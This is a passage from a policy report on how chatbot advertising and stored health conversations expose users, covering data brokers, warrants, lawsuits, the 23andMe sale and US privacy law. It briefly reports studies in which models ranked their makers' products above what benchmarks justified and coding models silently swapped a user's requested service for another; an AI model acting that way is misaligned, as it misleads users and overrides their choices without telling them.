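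One of the two studies compared a chatbot with ordinary web search on questions about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The chatbot's answers were more objective and less commercially biased than the search results. People who don't ask a chatbot may read a seller's website instead. However, the study covered only 17 questions and one family of models. The other study gave models 20 obesity cases and found that they repeatedly chose certain branded drugs, but it did not test whether commercial influence was the reason. A model may favour a brand simply because doctors prescribe it often or it has the most published research.

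Wójcik and colleagues describe their review as a theory article, not a systematic review, and they left several large databases out of their search. Some of the authors work for LUX MED, a private healthcare company with an interest in where patients book appointments. The team finished searching almost four months before the drug-ad experiment appeared. That experiment is good evidence that ads can change a model's choice of drug, but it was a simulation, so it doesn't alter the review's finding about chatbots in actual use.

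Two studies are also far too few to show that steering doesn't happen. Researchers have found steering outside health. Wójcik and colleagues cite one study in which models ranked AI products from their own makers about 0.2 places higher than benchmark scores justified. In another, models writing software sometimes silently replaced the service a user had asked for with a different one. They warn against assuming that effects in medicine are the same size.

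A study that looked only at the wording of health answers could miss some steering. Wójcik and colleagues imagine two chatbots that both advise a patient to see a clinician. The second also offers a button that books a visit at a clinic its owner runs and fills in the form from the conversation, while patients who want a different clinic have to search for it themselves. The advice is identical, but the second chatbot will probably send many more patients to its owner's clinic. The button may be convenient for patients, and it doesn't prove bad intent. But links can be dangerous even when the advice is sound. The review cites an audit of AI search tools in which medically sound answers came with links to illegal online pharmacies.

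## Health data in the hands of brokers, insurers, courts and new owners

Even if a chatbot gives unbiased answers and carries only suitable ads, its users' health data can still cause them trouble. Once a company has stored a profile, others can buy it, demand it in court, steal it or acquire it along with the company. One of these events can lead to another. In 2023, hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. According to *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, the resulting legal claims were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances before it went bankrupt and put its customers' data up for sale.

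A chatbot without ads poses many of the same risks if it stores conversations. Advertising adds to them because it gives the company a reason to keep topic labels, inferred health data and conversion data that it wouldn't need just to answer questions. A label such as "possible arthritis" is also much easier to search for than a single remark in years of chat.

### What data brokers offered for sale

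Kim (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, describes a two-month attempt to find out what brokers would sell. Kim, then a student at Duke University, contacted 37 brokers, told them she was a researcher and asked about data on people with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Twenty-six replied, eight of them only with automated messages, and 11 were willing and apparently able to sell the data.

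One broker advertised the names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or cancer, along with their race and ethnicity. It was willing to sell to Kim within her $2,500 budget and mentioned no apparent limits on what she could do with the data. Other brokers offered only totals or de-identified records, and Kim often couldn't tell which kind she would get. The ten brokers with whom she had the most contact all asked why she wanted the data, but she saw little sign that they checked her answer.

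The data was cheap. One broker charged $275 per 1,000 records, with a minimum order of 5,000 records ($1,375). Another charged 20 cents a record for 10,000 records and 6 cents a record for 435,780. Annual licences ranged from $15,000 to more than $100,000.

These prices, which work out at $60 to $275 per 1,000 records, help explain why an advertising platform might prefer to keep its health data. In the invented auction earlier, the platform earned $60 for showing one ad to each of 1,000 people with a relevant illness. It would therefore earn as much as it would from selling the data once after showing each person between one and five ads, and it would still have the data.

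Kim's results are nearly four years old, and some states have since restricted the sale of health data. She found most of the brokers by searching for phrases such as "mental health data for sale", so the proportion willing to sell was probably higher than in the industry as a whole. She also relied on what sales representatives offered, which doesn't show that the people on a list had the illness.

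A representative of an advertising technology firm told Kim that the firm wasn't really in the business of selling data, but offered to ask a manager about a deal for data from organisations it advertised for, such as hospitals and drug companies. Kim doesn't report that any deal followed. But the offer suggests how data collected for advertising could reach a stranger through a contractor, even if the hospital or platform had promised not to sell it.

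### Insurers and employers

Kim cites earlier investigations which found that brokers had sold data to health insurers. It is a further step to claim that an insurer charged someone more because of an inferred illness, and for many health plans that would be illegal. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars insurers from considering applicants' health when they sell most individual and small-employer plans. Other kinds of insurance have different rules:

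| Type of insurance | Can the insurer consider an applicant's health? |
|---|---|
| Most individual and small-employer health plans | No, though many can charge tobacco users more |
| Large-employer health plans | Not to charge one employee more than another, but the group's overall claims can affect the price |
| Short-term health plans | Generally yes, subject to state law |
| Life, disability and long-term care insurance | Generally yes, subject to state law |

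Life insurers have the clearest legal use for health data. They can already ask applicants about their health, and applicants who lie may lose their cover. Insurers would learn most from the chatbot profiles of people who have symptoms but no diagnosis, such as a man who asks about chest pain and never sees a doctor. But these profiles would be unreliable, since the man might have been asking about his father. For now, the idea that insurers use chatbot conversations to price policies is speculation.

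The same is true of employers who screen job applicants this way. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers with at least 15 staff from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and from rejecting a qualified applicant because of a disability. But an applicant turned down because of a purchased profile might never find out.

Employers have obtained chatbot conversations through lawsuits. TechSpot describes a Michigan case in which a tyre salesman's former employer accused him of taking customers to a rival. He had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could recover deleted emails, and the employer used his messages to argue that he had tried to hide evidence. The case did not involve health, but an employee who sued over a workplace injury might face a similar demand for conversations about the injury.

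### How police obtain private messages

The clearest example of private messages leading to a health-related prosecution predates the widespread use of chatbots. In 2022, police in Norfolk, Nebraska, were investigating how Jessica Burgess and her teenage daughter Celeste had handled fetal remains, after the two told police that Celeste had had a stillbirth. According to News Channel Nebraska's *Mother in Madison County abortion case sentenced to two years in prison*, Celeste checked her Facebook messages to confirm the date, and a detective then sought a warrant for the messages.

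WHYY's *Nebraska cops used Facebook messages to investigate an alleged illegal abortion* reports that authorities said the messages showed the pregnancy had ended in an abortion. The mother later admitted buying abortion pills. She received two years in prison, and her daughter received 90 days in jail.

The case shows that a company may have to hand over intimate health data that its users regarded as private. The police were already investigating both women when they asked Facebook for the messages, though, so the case isn't evidence that police can use a platform's data to discover who has had an abortion. The evidence was also the messages themselves, not anything Facebook had inferred for advertising.

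More prosecutors may now want private messages and chatbot conversations as evidence. Resnick (2026), in *Over 900 women charged for criminal conduct during pregnancies*, reports charges in 23 states during the three years after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. The count doesn't show how many of these cases involved private messages or chatbots.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that police should need a warrant to get an American's chatbot conversations from the company that runs the chatbot. Her reasoning is that prompts and answers are the contents of electronic communications, which the federal Stored Communications Act protects. Courts have applied that description to exchanges between people and websites for more than 20 years, even though no human is at the other end. A federal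 agent also cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have copied an old template.

OpenAI's policy is to give police the content of conversations only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also mentions subpoenas in its policy. Subpoenas are usually easier to get than warrants because they don't require a judge to find probable cause.

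TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025. This was over four times as many as a year earlier, but only about one account for every ten million weekly users.

Police can often find conversations on a suspect's phone without asking the company, and a defence lawyer told The Washington Post that most people agree to a search. OpenAI also contacts the police itself if its reviewers see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In one Florida case, it alerted the FBI to a man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats.

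Police without a suspect could also use a warrant to ask a company to identify everyone who had used a chatbot to find out where to buy abortion pills. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant. The October 2025 warrant to OpenAI raised fears of such searches because it involved a user's prompts, but Stanford CIS (2025) judged that it was properly limited to one person.

OpenAI requires legal demands to identify the accounts they concern, which should rule out reverse warrants if the company keeps to the policy. Google's experience is a reason for caution. After it began complying with reverse warrants for everyone who had been in a particular place, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. A reverse search would presumably be easier for a chatbot company that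 labels conversations by topic for advertising.

### Conversations as evidence in lawsuits

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenager, identified as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In the conversation the article quotes, he asks what his father meant by a remark about a possible settlement.

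By late July 2026, R.K.C. had settled with three of the companies, and his lawyers had dropped the case against Meta. One of the lawyers said the ChatGPT messages hadn't affected the outcome. Still, the case suggests that people who sue over harm to their mental health may have to let the other side read what they told a chatbot about it.

The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in only 12 public court cases over two years, although there may be many more cases that never became public. In general, these conversations have none of the legal protection that covers what people tell a doctor, therapist or lawyer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for more protection, but courts have not recognised a privilege for chatbot conversations. A federal judge in New York let prosecutors use a defendant's conversations with Claude, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer.

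Chatbot companies can also hold and disclose these records when a user's family sues them. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after their son's suicide, and OpenAI submitted full transcripts of his conversations to the court under seal, PolitiFact reports. In December 2026, a federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT records linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, with most redactions removed, although OpenAI wanted to keep them confidential, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Although this isn't a health case, it shows that a company may be unable to keep conversations private even when it wants to.

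Courts can also require a company to keep data from people who have no connection to a lawsuit. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. It objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users control how long it keeps their conversations.

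The order covered OpenAI's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not its enterprise and education plans. Someone who discussed an abortion and deleted the conversation that June could reasonably have expected it to be gone by August, but OpenAI had to keep it.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York still required the company to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data, and that it was not handing any of it over at that time.

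A separate order required OpenAI to hand over conversations, and the publishers obtained 20 million that OpenAI had sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). These conversations predate the preservation order, so users had presumably not deleted them.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judge thought this acceptable because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with it. A second judge upheld the decision in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

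If about 5% of the 20 million conversations concerned healthcare, the share OpenAI reports for ChatGPT messages generally, the publishers received roughly a million health conversations. Removing names protects most of these users fairly well, especially since the publishers were looking for copied articles. It gives less protection to someone who describes a rare disease, their job and their town. There is no indication that anyone has identified a user from these logs.

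### What happens to privacy promises in a sale

A company's next owner may want to use its data differently. 23andMe's bankruptcy, filed in March 2025, is the best-documented recent test of what happens to a company's promises in that situation. By the sale hearing that June, 23andMe had about 13 million customers according to the court, though OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) puts the number at more than 15 million.

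In earlier versions of its privacy statement, 23andMe told customers that it "does not sell, lease, or rent" their individual information without explicit consent. But it had also warned in every version since 2007 that it might sell personal information in a merger or asset sale. Customers who read only the summary would probably have missed this.

Bidding for the genetic testing company 23andMe opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, later won with $305 million. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. Five states still opposed it at the end, arguing that their genetic privacy laws required 23andMe to get each customer's separate consent before transferring their data.

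Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June 2025. 23andMe had argued that because its privacy policy allowed a sale, bankruptcy law freed it from the state laws. Walsh rejected that argument, but he found that the sale complied with those laws because 23andMe would move its data into a new, wholly owned company and then sell that company to TTAM. He held that moving data to a subsidiary so that the same business could continue didn't require separate consent. The state laws also didn't restrict who could own the subsidiary.

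A law that requires consent for transfers of data may therefore not apply when the company holding the data has a new owner. But Walsh suggested that the requirement could still apply if a company moved genetic data to an affiliate that marketed medicines.

An independent privacy ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, had recommended asking every customer to opt in. Walsh declined to require this, partly because customers would be dealing with the same business and staff. He also thought the parties would avoid the requirement by reorganising 23andMe under TTAM's ownership, which would not require customer consent. That would have cost perhaps $20 million and left customers without the extra protections TTAM had offered.

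TTAM agreed to:

- keep 23andMe's existing privacy policy
- let customers delete their data or opt out of research permanently
- not share personal information with insurers
- accept limits on future sales and mergers
- set up an independent privacy board
- pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring

The promise about insurers matters most for life, disability and long-term care insurance, since federal law already bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums. The Missouri Attorney General's Office credits the states' objections for the new conditions. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts after the bankruptcy filing.

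This was a relatively good outcome for customers, but it depended on a founder who wanted to continue the business and on pressure from dozens of states. A little-known therapy app might not attract either. A buyer with an advertising business could also gain more by changing how the app used its data.

OpenAI similarly says in its health privacy notice that it doesn't sell personal data, including data collected through its health feature, but that it may disclose personal data "in connection with a business transaction". Both statements can be true, as 23andMe's customers discovered. 23andMe's policy at least stated that its privacy terms would apply to a buyer, whereas OpenAI's health notice doesn't state whether a buyer would have to keep the promise not to target ads using synced data.

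OpenAI accepts that Washington's health data law may cover some of the information in ChatGPT's health area. A lawyer at EPIC overstated the problem when the area launched, telling The Record that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises. The lawyer also said OpenAI could change its terms at any time, which could matter in a bankruptcy. Walsh held that the bankruptcy rule on selling personal data applies to the privacy policy in force when the company files, not the one a customer originally accepted. If another court followed him, someone who connected her hospital records to ChatGPT in July 2026 couldn't rely under that rule on the broader advertising promise OpenAI was making then, although she might still have a claim under other laws.

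## United States law on health data outside the clinic

The woman who connected her hospital records to ChatGPT would get little help from HIPAA if OpenAI later changed how it used them. Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 mainly to improve health insurance and combat waste and fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, the law required the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards only if Congress did not pass a health privacy law within a set time. Congress did not, and the standards HHS wrote apply to the institutions that provide and pay for care. When other companies hold their health data, Americans rely on consumer protection law and on their states.

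### Where HIPAA stops

A hospital that puts a chatbot on its patient portal must follow HIPAA as a healthcare provider. A company that runs the chatbot for the hospital is a "business associate" and must sign a contract limiting what it does with patients' information. Neither can normally sell the conversations or use them to market another firm's products without the patient's written authorisation.

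The company behind a consumer chatbot has no such duties, because it works for the user, not for a hospital. The same company can have these duties for another product. OpenAI also offers hospitals a version of ChatGPT on terms meant to support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA doesn't cover some human professionals either, such as a therapist who takes only cash and never bills an insurer electronically.

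Whether HIPAA protects a health record depends on who holds it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* gives the example of a prescription list, which HIPAA protects at the pharmacy but not in the discount app where the customer looks for a coupon. When a hospital sends a patient a copy of her records at her request, HIPAA no longer covers that copy, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*.

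More records will probably leave HIPAA's protection soon. HHS published new rules on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, traces many of the changes to a proposal from January 2021. According to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, providers will have 15 days to answer a request for records, half the current limit. They must also send electronic records to a patient's health app for free. Providers generally have 180 days to comply after the rules take effect.

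The new HIPAA rules make it easier for patients to move their records into a consumer chatbot, which is a real gain for people with complicated illnesses. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) quotes Kristen Valdes, who runs a health data company and has had to use more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. But the rules distinguish apps that serve the patient from products that act for a healthcare organisation, and they don't extend HIPAA to the chatbot company that receives the records.

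### Trackers on public hospital pages

HIPAA also covers less of a hospital's website than HHS once claimed. In December 2022, HHS warned hospitals that trackers on their sites could unlawfully disclose patient information. The warning included pages that need no login, if a tracker linked a visitor's IP address to a page about a particular illness or provider. The American Hospital Association and others sued.

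In March 2024, HHS revised its guidance so that whether HIPAA covered a visit to a hospital's website depended on why the person had visited. A patient seeking a second opinion on a tumour would disclose information about her own health, but a student researching cancer services for a term paper would not. The tracker sends the same data in both cases, so a hospital couldn't tell which visits the law covered.

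In June 2024, Judge Mark Pittman of the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, struck down this part of the guidance in *American Hospital Association v. Becerra*. HIPAA protects information that both identifies a person and relates to that person's health. Pittman held that an IP address combined with a visit to a public page doesn't qualify, because the combination doesn't show whether the visit concerns anyone's health or, if it does, whose. HHS appealed that August but withdrew the appeal within days.

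HIPAA still limits hospitals' use of trackers on pages behind a login, where hospitals know that visitors are patients. The ruling also doesn't restrict the consumer protection and state laws described below. Its reasoning fits chatbots poorly because visitors may say why they came. If a visitor tells a hospital's public chatbot that she has found a lump, a tracker that captured her words with her IP address would disclose far more than a page visit.

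Pittman's approach is nearly the opposite of the European judges' in *Lindenapotheke*, where an only probable link between a customer and a medicine was enough for order data to count as health data.

### The FTC's two tools

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against most companies that HIPAA doesn't bind. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

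A company outside HIPAA can break the law through unfair practices even if it follows its privacy policy. Johnson leaves this out, writing that such companies break the law only if they use or disclose data in ways their privacy policies don't state. The FTC has relied on unfairness in cases about the sale of location data. In *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (2026), Scaturro and Zenda report that the FTC barred one company from selling data collected from phones during visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics, but that little stops other companies from doing the same.

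Under its general power, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. It typically obtains an order that restricts the company's conduct, and can seek fines if the company later breaks that order.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first violation. It dates from 2009 and covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, along with some firms that deal with those companies. A personal health record is an electronic record of someone's health information that is technically able to draw on several sources and exists mainly for that person's use.

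In 2024, the FTC amended its Health Breach Notification Rule to make clear that it covers many health apps and that a "breach of security" includes an unauthorised disclosure as well as a hack. An app that deliberately sends users' diagnoses to an advertising platform without their authorisation has therefore had a breach and must notify every affected user and the FTC. If the breach involves at least 500 people, the notices are due within 60 days of discovery. If 500 or more of them live in one state, the app must also tell the local media. In 2023, the FTC used the older version of the rule against GoodRx, a prescription discount company.

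### A chatbot that keeps the data to itself

A chatbot company might use people's health conversations to choose ads on its own service without sharing the conversations with anyone. Whether this is deceptive depends mostly on what the company told its users.

The FTC would have a simple case against a company that promised not to use health conversations for ads and then did. If a company used them without mentioning it in its privacy policy, the agency could argue that the omission misled users, since many would have written less had they known. That argument is weaker if the company clearly explained the practice before the conversation began. A vague sentence deep in a privacy policy might not count as a clear explanation, because the FTC considers the overall impression that reasonable users get.

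An unfairness case would be harder because the FTC would have to show substantial injury from ads that the company chose internally, and most of the evidence on such injuries comes from small studies of social media. The company could reply that users can switch off personalisation and that ads pay for a free service. The FTC's best case would involve a specific harmful pattern, such as showing casino ads to people who had disclosed a gambling problem and had no effective way to opt out.

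The Health Breach Notification Rule probably wouldn't apply to this company. A chatbot that can connect to hospital records and Apple Health seems to meet the definition of a personal health record, at least for the connected part, while one that stores only what users type is less likely to meet it. But a breach requires someone to acquire the data without the user's authorisation, and the company already had it. The FTC's commentary on the 2024 amendment could be read as treating a later, unauthorised use of lawfully obtained data as a breach, though a company would surely contest that reading in court.

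The result changes if the company adds a tracker that sends an advertising platform data on which users asked about depression. That is a disclosure, and it is also a breach if users hadn't authorised it and the product counts as a personal health record. The FTC's stronger tool therefore covers leaks of health data much better than it covers platforms that keep their inferences and auction access to users' attention.

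In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots make money and how they use and share what people say in conversation. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State's law covers internal use most broadly. Most of its duties took effect on 31 March 2024 for larger companies and three months later for small businesses. It has no minimum company size or revenue, so a therapy app run by two people must comply if it serves people in the state.

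The Act allows a company to collect consumer health data only with the consumer's consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. It defines "collect" unusually broadly, to include inferring, deriving and otherwise processing the data. A chatbot company whose software labels a user "possible arthritis" is therefore collecting health data a second time, even though it already had the conversation.

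Consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a company can't obtain it through general terms of use or a deceptive design. Sharing the data with another company requires separate consent, unless sharing is necessary for the requested service. The law treats contractors that process data on the company's instructions differently, but an advertising platform that uses the data for its own purposes wouldn't qualify as such a contractor.

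A company that wants to sell the data needs a signed authorisation, which must:

- identify the data, the seller and the buyer
- explain why the seller is selling the data and how the buyer will use it
- state that the company can't make its service conditional on a signature
- explain how to revoke the authorisation

The authorisation expires after a year. Few people would sign such a document for a chatbot company, so for most purposes the requirement works as a ban. The requirement does not apply to mergers and acquisitions in which the buyer takes over the business and follows the Act. If only this law applied, a sale like 23andMe's could therefore go ahead without each customer's signature.

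People can also withdraw consent, have their data deleted and ask which companies received it. The Act bans using a virtual boundary within 2,000 feet of a health care facility to track patients, collect their health data or send them health-related ads.

The argument that ads are "necessary" to a free chatbot because they fund it is weak. A user who asks about her stiff fingers hasn't asked for an ad, and the company could show her ads unrelated to her health. Personalisation that is switched on by default wouldn't count as consent. A company therefore probably needs to ask Washington residents before using their past health conversations to choose ads. Contextual advertising raises a similar problem, because labelling the current conversation to match it with an ad can involve inferring health data.

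The Act's definition doesn't depend on which part of a product someone used. It could therefore cover symptoms typed into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation as well as those entered in the health feature, where OpenAI accepts that the law may apply.

The state attorney general and individuals can both enforce the Act through Washington's Consumer Protection Act. A violation automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice, but someone who sues must still prove injury to their "business or property", and distress alone doesn't qualify. A person who paid for an app whose maker broke its promises could claim part of the price, but a user of a free chatbot would have to prove another kind of loss. Courts can triple the damages, up to $25,000, and order the company to pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees.

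Cassaundra Maxwell filed the first private suit under the Act, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, in federal court in Seattle in February 2025. She alleges that Amazon's advertising code, which other companies had built into ordinary phone apps, collected users' location and other data without the consent the Act requires. She argues that precise location can show that someone has sought health care. The case does not concern a chatbot, but the court may have to decide two questions that also matter for chatbots. One is whether the Act covers data that *could* reveal a visit to a clinic without proof that the visit took place. The other is whether losing control of personal data counts as an injury to property.

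### Nevada, Maryland, California and New York

Like Washington's law, Nevada's took effect on 31 March 2024 and requires consent to collect health data, separate consent to share it, and written authorisation to sell it. Unlike Washington's, it doesn't let individuals sue, and it covers only data that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. A chatbot company that only stores a recipe request mentioning insulin may fall outside the law, but the law would apply once the company used that request to put the user in a diabetes group. OpenAI's health notice names both laws.

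Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act relies less on consent. It took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing of data since April 2026. It prohibits collecting, processing or sharing sensitive data unless this is "strictly necessary" for a specific product or service the consumer requested, and it bans the sale of sensitive data altogether. Health data counts as sensitive if the company uses it to identify someone's health status.

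On a plain reading of Maryland's law, a chatbot company can't use a resident's inferred illness to choose ads even if she clicks "agree". This protects people who click through every notice, but it may keep someone from seeing ads for treatments she would like to hear about. The law generally covers only companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 Maryland residents, or 10,000 if the company earns more than a fifth of its revenue from selling data. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

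California has two relevant laws. The older one, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, was written for doctors but now also treats some software companies as health care providers. These include businesses that offer apps designed to maintain medical information so that people can manage it, or services for mental or reproductive health. Such a company needs authorisation to disclose medical information, sell it or use it for marketing. Patients can sue over a negligent release and recover $1,000 each without proving actual loss.

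A therapy app fits that law fairly well, and a chatbot feature that stores hospital records and explains them to the patient arguably does too. A general chatbot that receives medical questions is a harder case, because its maker didn't design it to maintain medical information.

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers larger companies in any industry but mostly leaves adults to opt out. They can tell a company not to sell their data or share it for advertising based on their activity across different businesses, and they can limit how it uses sensitive data, including health data, to infer things about them. The right to limit is the relevant one when a chatbot company targets ads using only its own conversations, because that isn't "sharing" under the Act. The Act also restricts uses that people wouldn't reasonably expect. In July 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55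 million to settle California's claims that it had, among other things, passed advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader had received a diagnosis.

New York nearly adopted a stricter law than any of these. In January 2025, its legislature passed a health privacy bill that would have barred companies from processing health information unless this was strictly necessary for a listed purpose or the person had signed an authorisation. Companies would have had to wait at least 24 hours after someone first used their product before asking for a signature, when the person would be less likely to agree just to get past a screen. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in December 2025, objecting that it was so broad that companies would be unsure which information it covered.

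About 20 states have general privacy laws, and many of them require consent before a company processes sensitive data such as a diagnosis. A company that operates nationally could apply the strictest rule everywhere or treat users differently by state. The second option earns more from advertising but requires the company to know where each user lives.

### State laws on chatbots

Utah has the most direct rule on ads in a health chatbot. Its HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers mental health chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that converse as a therapist would and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The company behind the chatbot may not use what a Utah user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except in ads for the chatbot itself. If the chatbot promotes a product in conversation,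 it must clearly label this as advertising and disclose any sponsorship.

The law also bars the company from selling or sharing users' messages or identifiable health information, with limited exceptions such as a transfer to a health care provider with the user's consent. It restricts internal use as well, and its advertising ban covers both contextual ads and ads based on a stored profile.

Utah's law applies to very few products, though. ChatGPT and Meta AI are general assistants, and their makers would argue that no reasonable person would mistake them for therapists. But many people use them for emotional support, so the strictest advertising rule may not cover most of the conversations it was designed for.

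Washington (HB 2225) and Oregon (SB 1546) passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026, and Student Privacy Compass lists both as signed. The laws deal mainly with telling users they are talking to software, protecting children and responding to suicidal users, not with advertising. Both let individuals sue. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Washington used the same method as in My Health My Data, while Oregon added fixed damages. It also warns that the definitions are broad enough to cover ordinary business chatbots that try to build loyalty.

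### Bills in Congress

In January 2026, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* that "it's up to each company to set the rules" for health data outside HIPAA. That is too strong for residents of Washington or Maryland, which have laws covering such data, but close to the truth in states without such laws. Two bills in Congress would change companies' freedom to set their own rules.

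Representative Mary Gay Scanlon of Pennsylvania and four other House Democrats introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* on 25 June 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version on 13 July with Bernie Sanders, Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden. Warren had proposed an earlier version in 2022. In its announcement, *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*, Warren's office presented the 2026 bill partly as a response to people entering private health data into AI systems.

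The House bill defines health data to include any search for health information, "including through prompts" entered into an AI system, and covers inferred data as well as data people state. It would prohibit data brokers from selling or sharing health or location data, and anyone from selling such data to a broker or sharing it with one. It makes exceptions for uses that HIPAA permits, newsworthy information and disclosures the person has validly authorised. The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals could sue. Fines could reach 15% of the parent company's revenue over the previous 12 months, and the FTC would receive $1 billion to spend by September 2035.

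The bill would not affect a company's internal use of health data. A chatbot company could still infer that a user has arthritis and auction ad space on that basis, because it wouldn't be making the data available to anyone. Warren's office says the bill would ban brokers from "collecting" health data, but the text prohibits only selling, sharing and similar transfers.

The bill's coverage of sales also has a gap. It defines a broker as a company that provides, in exchange for something of value, data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. A chatbot company collects prompts directly from its users. If it sold those prompts to a life insurer, neither company would clearly be a broker, so the ban might not apply. The ban would be more likely to apply if the chatbot company sold synced data, which comes from hospitals, or inferred data, which nobody gave it directly. Even then,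 the company could try to rely on an exclusion for services in which sensitive data isn't the product. Congress could close the gap by banning anyone from selling health data.

A separate bill, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (HIPRA, 2026), could apply to internal advertising. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it in November 2025, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, cosponsored it. The committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), the bill would require written authorisation to sell, license or transfer health data that HIPAA doesn't cover, or to use it for marketing. The bill leaves the detailed rules to HHS. If HHS adopted HIPAA's definition of marketing, which covers messages that encourage people to buy a product,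 a company would probably need authorisation to use someone's health data to choose ads.

HIPRA would also limit companies to the health data they reasonably need. According to Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, which quotes the bill, HHS would have to write binding rules on how much data companies may use to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model. Sahha sells health data software to app developers, so the bill could affect its customers.

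The Senate HELP Committee's rewritten version of the Health Information Privacy Reform Act drops two warnings that might have helped users. The committee's summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, which matches the bill as introduced, describes a duty to tell patients when records they have requested lose HIPAA's protection. Another provision would have required wellness apps to give a similar notice before generating any data and to let people decline.

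Petrie-Flom points out other limits. Individuals couldn't sue under HIPRA, and HHS and the FTC would have 18 months to write the rules. Agencies that expect lawsuits tend to write narrow rules, and HHS has reason to expect them. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down its extra protections for reproductive health records, about a year after HHS issued them. HIPRA would at least give HHS explicit authority and leave stronger state laws in force.

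Neither bill has become law. The Warren–Scanlon bill was referred to committees in both chambers and has no Republican sponsor in a Congress that Republicans control. HIPRA has broad support on its committee but still needs votes in the full Senate and the House. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### How each law treats the three acts

The table covers adult users, companies large enough for the law to apply, and advertising that isn't necessary for the service the user requested. Each state's law protects people in that state. "Authorisation" means a specific written permission, with stricter requirements than consent.

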